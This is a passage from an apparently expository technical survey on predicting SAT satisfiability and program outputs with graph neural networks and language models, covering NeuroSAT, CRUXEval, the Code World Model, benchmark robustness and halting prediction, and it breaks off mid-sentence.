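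This suggests why crude counts might remain useful as formulas grow. Total sign imbalance, summed over the variables, also varies by order √n. Suppose that a formula with unusually high imbalance behaves like one with slightly fewer clauses, and that this reduction is proportional to √n. If the transition's width is also of order √n, the reduction is a constant fraction of the width, and knowing the imbalance helps as much with a million variables as with 600. If the width grows faster than √n, the reduction becomes negligible by comparison, and knowing the imbalance adds less and less accuracy.

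Wilson's theorem gives only a minimum width, so both possibilities remain open. For 2-SAT, where each clause has two literals, the width is known to grow like n^(2/3), faster than √n. For 3-SAT, *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) described good upper bounds as completely lacking. Carenini's *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* then proved an upper bound of order n/log n, the first improvement in more than 25 years. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (Zakharov, 2026) reports that Carenini has since lowered the bound to n^(1/2 + 1/k) for clauses of k literals, or n^(5/6) for 3-SAT. If the true width were n^(5/6), a √n shift would cover a tenth as large a fraction of it each time n grew a thousandfold. Settling the conjecture this way would require closing the gap between √n and n^(5/6) and showing that the tree's features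 shift the transition as supposed.

Harmless clauses are also too rare to account for the measured accuracy. Wilson gives their share of all clauses as 1 − (1 − e^(−3c))³, where c is the number of clauses per variable. At the phase transition, this is about 8 in a million. A 600-variable formula has about 2,556 clauses, so only about one such formula in 50 contains even one harmless clause. The proven minimum width is correspondingly tiny. Ignoring a correction that vanishes for large n, it reaches one clause only when n is about four million. Wilson mentions a broader rule that also discards clauses containing a variable that always appears with the same sign, which is the extreme case of sign imbalance. By a similar estimate, one pass of this rule would remove about 13 clauses from a 600-variable formula.

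Experiments on smaller formulas had suggested that the width grows only like n^(1/3). Wilson's theorem shows that this growth rate cannot hold for all large n, but it may hold approximately at the sizes solvers can handle. At those sizes, a shift of order √n would cover a growing fraction of the width, which would fit the slight rise in accuracy from 100 to 600 variables. The rise would then be a poor guide to accuracy at millions of variables.

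### Dependence on the random generator

The two features work because the formulas are random. A satisfiable formula with 600 variables becomes unsatisfiable if we add three new variables and the eight clauses that contain all three in every combination of signs, because those clauses rule out all eight settings of the new variables. The new variables are balanced and make up half a percent of the total, so both features barely change. The tree will therefore usually give the same answer as before, although a short solver run would find the contradiction.

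Random formulas of this size almost never contain such a compact contradiction, so it doesn't matter here that the tree cannot detect one. Industrial formulas may well contain one, for instance when a design breaks a simple rule. The rescaling also requires thousands of similar formulas of the same size, which an engineer with an industrial formula doesn't have. The experiments tested only random 3-SAT at the transition, where they show that about forty seconds of arithmetic can yield a stable and moderately informative probability without any search.

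## Neural networks that predict satisfiability

Xu and colleagues relied on hand-designed features. A neural network can instead take the whole formula as input and learn from labelled examples which patterns matter. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained NeuroSAT this way in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, labelling each training formula only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

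### How NeuroSAT arrives at a probability

NeuroSAT is a graph neural network with a list of 128 numbers at each node. Each round has two steps. First, every clause adds up the messages from its literals and updates its numbers. Then every literal adds up the messages from its clauses and updates its own numbers, also taking into account the numbers of its negation. If h stands for a node's numbers, the two updates are roughly

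$$h_c \leftarrow U_C\Big(h_c,\ \sum_{\ell \in c} M_L(h_\ell)\Big), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow U_L\Big(h_\ell,\ h_{\lnot \ell},\ \sum_{c \ni \ell} M_C(h_c)\Big).$$

Training adjusts the message functions M and the update functions U. These are the same for every node and every round, so the network accepts formulas of any size and can run for any number of rounds. Renaming the variables, reordering the clauses or swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula does not affect satisfiability, and it also leaves the network's output unchanged.

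After the last round, another learned function turns each literal's numbers into a single vote. The network converts the average vote y into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−y)) that the formula is satisfiable, so an average of 0 means 50 percent and an average of 2 means 88 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. This score is strictly proper, like the Brier score.

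Selsam and colleagues trained the network on pairs of nearly identical formulas to stop it from relying on crude statistics, such as the number of clauses. To make a pair, they added random clauses, with a little over four literals on average, until MiniSat found that the formula had become unsatisfiable. They then negated one literal in the last clause, which always makes the formula satisfiable again. The formula had a solution before the last clause was added, and that solution must make every literal in the clause false, or the formula would still be satisfiable. Negating any one of those literals therefore makes the clause true with that solution.

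With 40 variables, these formulas have almost 200 clauses, and the two members of a pair differ in one literal out of about a thousand. Sign imbalance is almost the same for both, so a classifier that used only this feature would be right about half the time. Selsam and colleagues also tried a network that reads the clauses in sequence, without the graph, and it did no better than chance even on its training formulas.

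### Low confidence until a solution appears

NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 rounds. On new formulas with 40 variables, it classified 85 percent correctly overall, with 96 percent accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas and 73 percent on satisfiable ones.

On a satisfiable formula, almost every literal votes weakly for "unsatisfiable" during the first several rounds. Then a few scattered literals change their votes, and soon nearly all the literals vote strongly for "satisfiable" and stop changing. On an unsatisfiable formula this switch almost never happens, and the network keeps predicting "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for as long as it runs.

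The switch usually means that the network has found a solution. The literals' lists of numbers then fall into two clusters, one for the literals that are true in the solution and one for those that are false. Selsam and colleagues read off an assignment by setting the literals in one cluster to true, and tried the other cluster if that failed. Although the training data contained no assignments, this gave a satisfying assignment for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas, almost as many as the 73 percent that the network classified correctly.

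The uneven confidence is reasonable for a forecaster who has searched for a solution. Half of the test formulas are satisfiable, so if a search solves 70 percent of the satisfiable ones, a formula it leaves unsolved still has a 23 percent chance of being satisfiable. NeuroSAT predicts "unsatisfiable" for 96 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas and 27 percent of the satisfiable ones, so these predictions are wrong 22 percent of the time. Its "satisfiable" predictions are right 95 percent of the time. A forecaster who gave satisfiability a probability of 22 percent when NeuroSAT predicted "unsatisfiable" and 95 percent when it predicted "satisfiable" would have a Brier score of 0.12, half that of a constant forecast of 50 percent. The accuracy figures do not show whether NeuroSAT's own probabilities are close to these values.

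NeuroSAT reaches the answer "satisfiable" mostly by search, and it usually provides a satisfying assignment that anyone can check. When it answers "unsatisfiable", it is making a prediction that seems to be based mainly on the search having failed so far.

The same design behaves differently when trained on other data. Selsam and colleagues trained a second network, NeuroUNSAT, on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three known contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. It classified all the test formulas correctly and voted strongly for "unsatisfiable" when the contradiction was present. They believe it memorised these patterns, and they found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove unsatisfiability. They trained another version to predict whether each literal is true in some solution. It made good predictions within a few rounds, with errors in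 both directions and no sudden switch, which is closer to what people usually mean by prediction. In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, Selsam and Bjørner (2019) later trained a simplified NeuroSAT to pick out the contradictory parts of real problems.

### More rounds and new kinds of problem

NeuroSAT solves more formulas when it runs for longer, as a search should. With the 26 rounds used in training, it solved fewer than 10 percent of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables. It solved 25 percent with four times as many rounds, although these formulas have 2^160 times as many possible assignments as any it was trained on. Only the amount of computation changed, so this is a clear case of a probability moving towards the truth without new data.

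However, a failed search is weaker evidence of unsatisfiability for larger formulas. If half of the formulas are satisfiable and the network solves only a quarter of those, an unsolved formula has a 43 percent chance of being satisfiable, compared with 23 percent at 40 variables. A network that voted "unsatisfiable" as strongly as it did at 40 variables would therefore be overconfident.

Selsam and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT on formulas that encode questions about small graphs, such as whether the nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. They generated 7,200 of these formulas, kept the 4,888 satisfiable ones and ran the network for 512 rounds. It solved 85 percent of them, while survey propagation, a hand-designed algorithm that also passes messages along the formula's graph, solved none on its own. This is impressive evidence that the learned search transfers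 to new problems. But the test left out the unsatisfiable formulas, so it provides little evidence of how well NeuroSAT's probabilities transfer.

### Predicting at the phase transition

In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020) returned to random 3-SAT at the phase transition, using formulas far too large for this kind of search. They generated 10,000 formulas at each of 11 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, with exactly half of them satisfiable.

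They compared NeuroSAT's design, run for 32 rounds, with an *exchangeable* network, which keeps a list of numbers for each occurrence of a variable in a clause. Each layer updates each list using averages over the lists for the same variable, the same clause and the whole formula. The network has eight layers, each with its own learned weights, so it cannot run longer on a difficult formula. Training both networks to also predict the variables' values in a solution raised their accuracy on satisfiability by one or two percentage points.

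The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns of results are for models trained and tested on formulas of the same size, and the last three are for models trained only on formulas with 100 variables.

| Variables | Random forest | Exchangeable | NeuroSAT design | Forest, trained on 100 | Exchangeable, trained on 100 | NeuroSAT design, trained on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 75.1 | | | |
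| 200 | 73.4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 69.5 | 75.9 | 70.4 |
| 300 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 78.8 | 71.1 | 78.0 | 72.9 |
| 400 | 71.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 68.1 | 75.6 | 71.1 |
| 500 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 79.5 | 71.6 | 77.7 | 68.6 |
| 600 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 80.9 | 68.3 |

Across all 11 sizes, both networks averaged about 79 percent and a forest with hand-designed features averaged 73 percent. Each figure in the first three columns comes from 1,000 test formulas, so sampling error can move it by a point or two. The difference between the two networks is therefore negligible, but their lead over the forest is too large to be sampling error. The 600-variable results need some caution because the forest also does nearly six points better there than at 550 variables, which suggests that this set of formulas was easier to classify.

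Running the exchangeable network on 600-variable formulas was also more than a hundred times faster than computing the hand-designed features, which include the slow linear program. If the network were calibrated and equally likely to be right on every formula, its 79 percent accuracy would give a Brier score of about 0.17.

These networks are very unlikely to be finding solutions. Solver time grows exponentially over this range, from milliseconds to hours, but the networks' accuracy rises slightly even though they use the same small number of layers or rounds throughout. More likely, they have learned richer versions of the statistics that the forest uses. The exchangeable network trained on 100-variable problems still reached 81 percent accuracy on 600-variable problems, without having its inputs rescaled for each size, as Xu and colleagues did for the forest.

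Cameron and colleagues also tested whether the network's predicted probability of satisfiability rises as a formula loses clauses, as it should. They took a formula that the network had classified as unsatisfiable and removed random clauses one at a time, repeating this 20 times from the same formula. The predicted probability generally rose, but it may have fallen at some steps.

### Later benchmarks

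*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared several network designs on formulas from seven generators. Four of the generators produce one type of formula each: NeuroSAT's pairs, random 3-SAT at the transition, and two kinds of artificial formula that imitate industrial ones. The other three encode graph problems. In the paired data, the "easy" formulas have 10 to 40 variables and the "medium" ones 40 to 200. The designs had similar accuracy, so the table shows only NeuroSAT. For the last column, Li and colleagues trained separate networks of the same design to output a satisfying assignment. The column shows the percentage of satisfiable medium formulas these networks solved with the best of three training methods.

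| Source of formulas | Classified correctly, easy | Classified correctly, medium | Solved, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT's pairs | 96.0 | 78.0 | 37.3 |
| Random 3-SAT | 96.3 | 84.9 | 41.6 |
| Imitation industrial, by community | 98.8 | 99.6 | 70.8 |
| Imitation industrial, by popularity | 96.6 | 96.8 | 71.0 |
| Cliques | 97.9 | 89.4 | 56.6 |
| Dominating sets | 99.8 | 99.7 | 96.2 |
| Vertex covers | 100.0 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

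Suppose a predictor answers "satisfiable" only when it has found a solution, and finds solutions as often as the last column shows. Even if it is right about every unsatisfiable formula, its accuracy will be only 71 percent on medium random 3-SAT and 85 percent on the first kind of imitation industrial formula. The classifiers reached 85 and nearly 100 percent, respectively. A more natural explanation than better search is that they also use statistical differences between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, though they might be better at search than the networks trained for it.

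Li and colleagues found signs of search. They took a NeuroSAT trained only to classify, ran it on paired and random formulas, and read off an assignment after each round. At first the assignment changed a lot and the number of violated clauses fell quickly, then the assignment settled down. This resembles greedy local search, although the network changes many variables at once and can get stuck on an assignment that still violates some clauses.

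The Weisfeiler-Leman limit does not seem to be holding these networks back. Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025), in *MILP-SAT-GNN*, prove that for any finite collection of formulas, some network can classify them with an arbitrarily small chance of error if every node starts with an extra random number. The proof does not show that training would find that network. When Li and colleagues used random starting numbers, accuracy on paired and random formulas changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points.

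Accuracy falls more with formula size when the formulas come in pairs. Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, trained NeuroSAT on pairs with 10 to 40 variables. Its accuracy was 93 to 96 percent on formulas of the same size, 65 to 74 percent on those with 40 to 100 variables, and 54 to 59 percent on those with 100 to 200. The ranges come from training on different halves of the data, divided by properties such as how tree-like the graph is. Cameron and colleagues saw no such drop, probably because their formulas were not paired. A network can still give a useful probability for large unpaired formulas by using statistics that carry over from small ones. Those statistics don't distinguish the two formulas in a pair, so a network that cannot find the solution or the contradiction has little else to use.

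Fu and colleagues trained another design on the same pairs, and it transferred well to random 3-SAT, with an accuracy of 88 to 94 percent. On formulas about cliques, colourings and symmetries of graphs, it scored 47 to 60 percent, close to guessing. NeuroSAT's 85 percent on graph problems is compatible with this, since Selsam and colleagues counted only satisfiable formulas and allowed 512 rounds. Results on 12 real industrial formulas ranged from 57 to 86 percent, but that is too few formulas to support a conclusion.

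Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, measured how well the networks search for satisfying assignments. They tested a version of NeuroSAT trained to satisfy clauses and a later network called QuerySAT, and let both run for longer on larger formulas. On random formulas with up to 256 variables, NeuroSAT solved 84 percent of the satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause and 48 percent of those with four. QuerySAT solved 92 and 67 percent, and Focused Metropolis Search, a conventional local search program, solved 99.98 and 95 percent. The researchers counted a formula as satisfiable only if at least one tested algorithm solved it, so all these percentages may be slightly too high.

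They also estimated the ratio of clauses to variables at which each method stops finding solutions to very large 3-SAT formulas. The estimates were 3.8 for NeuroSAT, 4.1 for QuerySAT and 4.2 for Focused Metropolis Search, while solutions are thought to exist up to about 4.267. A very large formula with a ratio of 4 therefore almost certainly has a solution, but this NeuroSAT would almost always fail to find one. The ratio is enough to show that such a failure is not evidence of unsatisfiability.

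### How the training data can give away the answer

A network can score well without learning anything about logic if the program that generates the formulas leaves an artifact in only the satisfiable or only the unsatisfiable ones. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) notes that in extreme cases the network needs only superficial features of the graph. Machine-learning researchers call this *label leakage*.

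The clause-to-variable ratio is the best-known example. In an early experiment, *Graph Neural Networks and Boolean Satisfiability* (Bünz and Lamm, 2017) kept the ratio fixed within each dataset and included equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so the network could not use the ratio to tell them apart. Test accuracy was 70 percent at a ratio of 4.4, 64 percent at 6.6 and 67 percent at 10. These accuracies are much lower than many later ones, but the ratio cannot explain them.

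A solver can also leak the answer in a less obvious way. Li and colleagues, and later Fu and colleagues, trained networks on formulas to which they had added clauses that a solver learned during its search. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a NeuroSAT trained this way correctly classified 99.9 percent of random 3-SAT formulas with learned clauses added, and exactly 50 percent without them. Fu and colleagues suggest that the added clauses change the graph's fractal dimension, a measure of how its structure repeats at different scales. A simpler explanation is that the clauses a solver learns from an unsatisfiable formula amount to a proof, which leaves the contradiction only a few steps away. The network may have learned to detect those last steps.

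Generating data without a solver creates a similar risk. Labelling large formulas with a solver is slow, so Gal, Ascher and Haber (*Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, 2026) construct formulas whose answer they know in advance. For a satisfiable formula, they choose a hidden assignment and ensure that it makes at least one literal in every clause true. For an unsatisfiable one, they pick a few variables, usually three for 3-SAT, and include a clause on those variables for every pattern of negation, which gives eight clauses for three variables. They then fill in the rest so that the formula resembles a chosen benchmark in statistics such as clause length. Generating a pair of formulas with 250 variables takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 4 seconds when a solver has to find the labels.

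Every unsatisfiable formula made this way contains the compact contradiction that the two-feature tree cannot detect. A short program that checks for eight clauses on the same three variables would classify the generated 3-SAT formulas almost perfectly, and a network could learn to do the same, as NeuroUNSAT did. That check would be useless on ordinary random 3-SAT, where such contradictions almost never occur. Gal and colleagues add their formulas to solver-labelled ones and report that this improves predictions. Testing a network on solver-labelled formulas from a different generator would show whether it has learned the shortcut.

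### Language models on 3-SAT

A language model receives the formula as text, so the order of the clauses and the names of the variables can affect its answer. It can also learn shortcuts, such as always answering "satisfiable". Zhang and colleagues test for this with pairs of one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula, similar to the pairs in NeuroSAT's training data. A model must classify both formulas correctly to get credit for a pair, so always answering "satisfiable" scores 0 and guessing at random scores 25 percent. NeuroSAT's accuracies of 96 and 73 percent would give about 70 percent on its own pairs if its errors on the two formulas were independent.

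Hazra and colleagues tested language models on random 3-SAT across the phase transition. The models were much less accurate on the hard formulas near the transition. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, was a partial exception, and the researchers saw signs that it had learned the underlying reasoning. R1 was released in January 2025, so newer reasoning models may well do better.

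A reasoning model can write out a search much like MiniSat's, and on a formula with ten variables this may be enough to determine satisfiability. A correct answer may therefore come from solving the formula rather than predicting the result. To measure how well such a model predicts satisfiability, one would have to make it state a probability before it starts to reason, and then see how that probability changes as the reasoning gets longer.

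## Language models that predict program outputs

*Output prediction* means stating what a program returns on a given input without running it. A random guess is almost always wrong, because the output can be any number, string or list, whereas a formula is only satisfiable or unsatisfiable. But a person can find the output by working through the program line by line, and so can a language model if it has room to write out the steps. As with 3-SAT, a correct answer may therefore come from a guess or from a computation, and many tests count both as prediction.

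### From recurrent networks to CRUXEval

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each character. They generated short programs with known outputs, such as this one, which prints 25011:

```
j=8584
for x in range(8):
    j+=920
b=(1500+j)
print((b+7567))
```

The network had to learn even basic facts from examples, such as that 7 comes after 6 and that a plus sign means addition. It read each program only once, so Zaremba and Sutskever left out loops inside loops, which can take far more steps to run than the program has characters. The best training method raised the difficulty gradually but always mixed in some programs of random difficulty. With this method, a network learned to add two nine-digit numbers, predicting 99 percent of the answers' characters correctly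 when given the correct earlier digits. If the errors were independent, the network would get about 90 percent of ten-digit answers entirely right.

By 2021, much larger transformers could write simple programs but often failed to predict what those programs would return. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to a model having only a fixed number of layers to compute an immediate answer. They trained a 137-billion-parameter model to write an *execution trace*, the sequence of program states during a run, in a "scratchpad" before answering. On artificial programs with small loops, the trained model was right 41.5 percent of the time with a scratchpad and 20 percent without one.

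On human-written programs, writing traces helped only when there was enough training data. With 374 training tasks, the model solved 5 percent of the test tasks by writing traces and 10 percent by answering directly. After training on another 17,000 programs, it solved 17 percent with traces and 5 percent directly. Adding traces from further sources raised the result with traces to 27 percent. A task counted as solved only if the model was right on all three of the task's inputs. The test included only programs whose traces fit within 512 tokens, so these results are for short runs.

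Nye and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from seeing worked steps during training. They took models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen a scratchpad, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from writing the steps while answering.

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) created *CRUXEval*, which became a standard test of output prediction. They had a language model write 102,000 Python functions, then filtered out any with difficult arithmetic, long code or long running times. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes. They drew 800 functions at random from those that remained, each 3 to 13 lines long with one input. GPT-4 predicted 63 percent of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81 percent with a chain of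 thought.

One of the functions removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e". On "xxxxaaee" the first step does nothing, because the string ends in "e", so the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is the result of doing the two steps in the opposite order. Gu and colleagues also found that models that were better at writing code were not always better at predicting its output. WizardCoder, a model trained on data from GPT models, scored 73 percent on a test of writing code, compared with 54 percent for the model it was based on, but it did not do significantly better than that model on CRUXEval.

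### How the Code World Model predicts

The Code World Model, a language model that Meta released in September 2025, learned from traces on a much larger scale. *CWM* (2025), by the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, describes the model, which has 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. The team first gave it ordinary training on 8 trillion tokens, then trained it on 5 trillion more that included traces from Python's interpreter, the program that runs Python code. They ran over 120 million functions on generated inputs and recorded the local variables before and after each line. The model learned to continue such a trace from the code and the starting values. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes this as learning a transition function, which gives the next state from the program's current state and the statement to run. Another 75 million examples described runs in ordinary English. In the last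 stage, the model reasoned in words about mathematics and programming problems and received rewards for correct solutions.

The model can predict an output by writing a trace, by answering in one step or by reasoning in words. Take this function, slightly rewritten from one in the Meta team's example prompts, with the call f(1, 3):

```
def f(a, b):
    y = a
    for i in range(b):
        y = y + y * i
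    return y
```

To predict line by line, the model writes the statements in the order they would run, together with the variables. The table shows the values that change.

| Statement | New values |
|---|---|
| Call f(1, 3) | a = 1, b = 3 |
| y = a | y = 1 |
| for i in range(b) | i = 0 |
| y = y + y * i | none, since y stays at 1 |
| for i in range(b) | i = 1 |
| y = y + y * i | y = 2 |
| for i in range(b) | i = 2 |
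| y = y + y * i | y = 6 |
| for i in range(b) | none, and the loop ends |
| return y | the function returns 6 |

A model that predicts in one step must write the returned value immediately after reading the function and the call. It has to do any arithmetic inside its layers, and it may instead rely on what the function looks like. For example, many similar loops add i itself to a running total, and a reader who assumed this one did too would answer 4.

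A model that reasons in words can follow the loop too, or it can find a shortcut. Adding y × i to y is the same as multiplying y by i + 1, so the loop multiplies y by 1, 2 and 3. So f(a, b) is a times b factorial, and f(1, 3) is 6.

The next table gives the percentage of CRUXEval outputs that the model predicted correctly before and after the last stage of training. It has two one-step rows because the team asked for immediate answers in both an ordinary prompt and the trace format.

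| How the model answers | Before the last stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| One step, ordinary prompt | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| One step, trace format | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Full trace, line by line | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning in words | 83.3 | 94.3 |

Training with rewards greatly improved the scores for natural-language reasoning but hardly changed the others. Traces averaged 497 tokens, compared with 1,164 for natural-language reasoning. About 97 percent of the intermediate states in the CRUXEval traces exactly matched those in the real run.

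To measure how much the trace data contributed, the Meta team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. Accuracy on the reverse task, finding an input that leads to a given output, rose only from 45.8 to 51.5 percent, and success at fixing bugs in real software did not improve. The traces and the test both largely involve short Python functions, so some of the gain may be specific to such code.

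The small models may have had some room to write steps, since the small model's 73.9 percent is higher than the 66.6 percent that the full model scores in one step. If so, the ablation does not measure how much training on traces improved their immediate answers. An improvement this large would be interesting, because Nye and colleagues saw no such effect for addition.

### Guessing and executing in text

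A model that answers immediately guesses the output without writing out the program's execution, while a model that writes a trace executes the program in text, more slowly than an interpreter and with occasional mistakes. People call both of these prediction, but only the first can give a credence before computation, which is the probability the model assigns to each possible output before it writes any steps. Once a trace is complete, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether one of the steps was wrong.

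Guessing a program's output and executing the program are not fully distinct. The eight-layer transformers of He and colleagues could follow about 110 rearrangements without writing down intermediate steps, so a 64-layer network may well run a short loop internally before it writes anything. An immediate answer can also be a long list, in which case the model makes another pass through its layers for each token. Reasoning in words may replace execution with an argument, as the factorial shortcut does, but this is still computation, and a probability the model states afterwards reflects it.

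The Code World Model is 28 percentage points more accurate when it reasons before answering than when it answers the same questions immediately. It receives no new data while reasoning, so the improvement comes from computation alone, as it does when NeuroSAT runs for more rounds.

Predicting outputs with the model does not save computation on CRUXEval. By the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter, the model needs about 64 billion operations for each token it writes, or about 75 trillion for an average answer in words. An ordinary computer runs most of the benchmark's functions almost instantly. Output prediction is more useful for code that cannot run, for instance because part of it is missing, and for testing how well a model understands code.

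Benchmarks like CRUXEval mark one answer per question as right or wrong, so they do not directly measure a model's confidence in its answers. Checking whether that confidence is calibrated requires a separate test. Accuracy on a fixed set of public questions also does not show whether the model worked out the answer, recognised a familiar kind of function or remembered the question.

### New inputs, rewritten code and altered rules

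Changing the questions is one way to distinguish these possibilities. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave 14 models ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval programs. In separate tests, they kept the original inputs but rewrote the code without changing what it does. Some rewrites reordered parts of the program, turned one kind of loop into another or added lines that never run. Others replaced variable names with common but irrelevant ones. The table gives percentages for four of the models. The two columns for rewritten code come from a larger set of programs. Accuracy on the original code in that set was within 1.3 percentage points of the figures in the first column.

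| Model | Original | New inputs | Programs with all new inputs right | Restructured code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9 | 62.9 | 29.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro did almost as well on everything, which is good evidence that it can work out what short functions return. GPT-5.2 had the same score on the original questions but lost about 20 points with new inputs and 23 with rewritten code, even though it was OpenAI's flagship model when it came out in December 2025. GPT-5 Nano is a small, cheap model, and Spiess and colleagues suggest that it may be a compressed one and that this may have helped it generalise.

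GPT-5.2's drop seems more likely to come from memory of the published questions. In another test, the researchers kept the original programs and inputs but added instructions to track types and possible errors. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 76 percent, close to its accuracy on all the altered questions. A small part of this fall came from predicting errors that didn't occur. The rest would make sense if the model does well on the questions exactly as published and is right about three quarters of the time otherwise. The researchers also used each company's default settings, so the models may have done different amounts of hidden reasoning before they answered. If GPT-5.2 did little or none, its 76 to 80 percent would measure guessing, while Gemini's 99 percent would measure execution in text.

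Spiess and colleagues consider predicting the outputs for all ten new inputs correctly a better test of whether a model understands a program. This test is stricter, but even occasional mistakes lower the score sharply. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 Nano, which was right 96.6 percent of the time, would have gotten all ten inputs right for only 71 percent of programs. It did so for 83 percent. GPT-5.2 would have done so for 10 percent but reached 56 percent, so its errors were concentrated in certain programs.

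Some of the new inputs made a program crash, for example by making it look up the fifth item in a list of three. With the original prompt, which doesn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15 percent of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49 percent. When the prompt told the models to consider errors and included an example, the figures rose to 81 and 98 percent. The models could evidently predict many of these errors already, but the original wording led them to predict a returned value instead. A probability from such a model would likewise leave out possibilities that the question didn't mention.

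In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the programming language. They gave 11 models a program and the complete rules of a small C-like language, and asked for the final values of the program's variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of plus and minus, and of multiplication and division. Under those rules, y + y * i means y − y/i, so the factorial function above would try to divide by zero the first time through its loop. A model that relied on the operators' usual meanings would still answer 6. Another version replaced the usual symbols with letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script.

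Accuracy was as high as 90 percent under the ordinary rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points under altered rules and on more complex programs. This fits the researchers' view that the models rely on familiar meanings, but the range includes the effects of both complexity and the altered rules. People would also make mistakes if a plus sign meant minus, so the errors don't show that a model ignored the rules altogether. Writing out a complete trace was harder still, and the best system got 35 percent of long ones right.

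The unfamiliar letters add a separate difficulty because they take more tokens. The median human-written program took 142 tokens with the new letters and 81 with the usual symbols. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) avoids this by using new symbols that each take a single token. Its task is to predict whether a program will run successfully or break one of the language's rules, and which rule it will break if it does.

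### Programs that may run forever

A language model cannot show that a program runs forever just by tracing its execution in text, or that it halts on every input when there are too many inputs to try. The model has to find an argument or guess, and by Turing's theorem no method always works.

The Meta team tested this on 230 small Python programs translated from C, half of which halt on every input. A model that claimed a program can run forever had to name an input that makes it do so, and the team checked whether the program was still running on that input after five seconds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where always answering "halts" would score 50 percent.

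| Model | Immediate answer | Prompted chain of thought | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 37 | 55 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | 68 | 94 |

The immediate answers did no better than the constant answer, although the need for a working input makes this comparison a little harsh. With reasoning, both models were right 94 percent of the time, which surprised the team. Training on traces gave the Code World Model no advantage.

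The team warns that real software is far less balanced than the test, with hundreds or thousands of loops that end for every one that doesn't. If a thousand loops end for each one that runs forever, a model that classifies 94 percent of each kind correctly would raise about 60 false alarms for every endless loop it found. Only about 1.5 percent of the loops it flagged as endless would actually run forever.

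In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) used 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software that analyses other programs. About two thirds of the programs halt on every input. In the competition, correctly answering that a program halts earns 2 points. Correctly answering that it can run forever earns 1 point if a certificate of the endless run passes an automatic check. An answer of "unknown" scores 0. A false claim that a program can run forever loses 16 points, and a false claim that it always halts loses 32.

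Under these penalties, the best answer depends on how confident one is. If p is the probability that a program halts, answering "halts" has an expected score of 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 94 percent. The same threshold applies to "can run forever" if the certificate is sure to pass. Someone who is 90 percent confident should therefore answer "unknown", even though the answer they think more likely would usually be right.

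Sultan and colleagues took ten answers from a model to each question and accepted the verdict only if all ten agreed. This is a crude test of high confidence; they did not ask the models for probabilities. Requiring agreement raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895 but left 23 percent of the programs undecided. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and left only 3 percent undecided. It would have come second in the competition, although its limits on computing resources differed from those of the specialised tools. The programs and their correct answers are public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

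The models were much better at recognising that a program could run forever than at proving it. Only 41 percent of GPT-5's correct claims of this kind came with a certificate that passed the check, and the other certificates mostly failed because of their content, not their format. Without a valid certificate, a user can judge a claim mainly by how often the model has been right about similar programs.

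## How accuracy falls as a program runs longer

A language model that traces a program in text can make a mistake at any step, and one mistake usually makes the output wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it makes no mistake in n steps is pⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps and is 37 percent at 100. At 99.9 percent, it is 90 percent at 100 steps and falls below one half at 693.

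Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to work out how long a run can be. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

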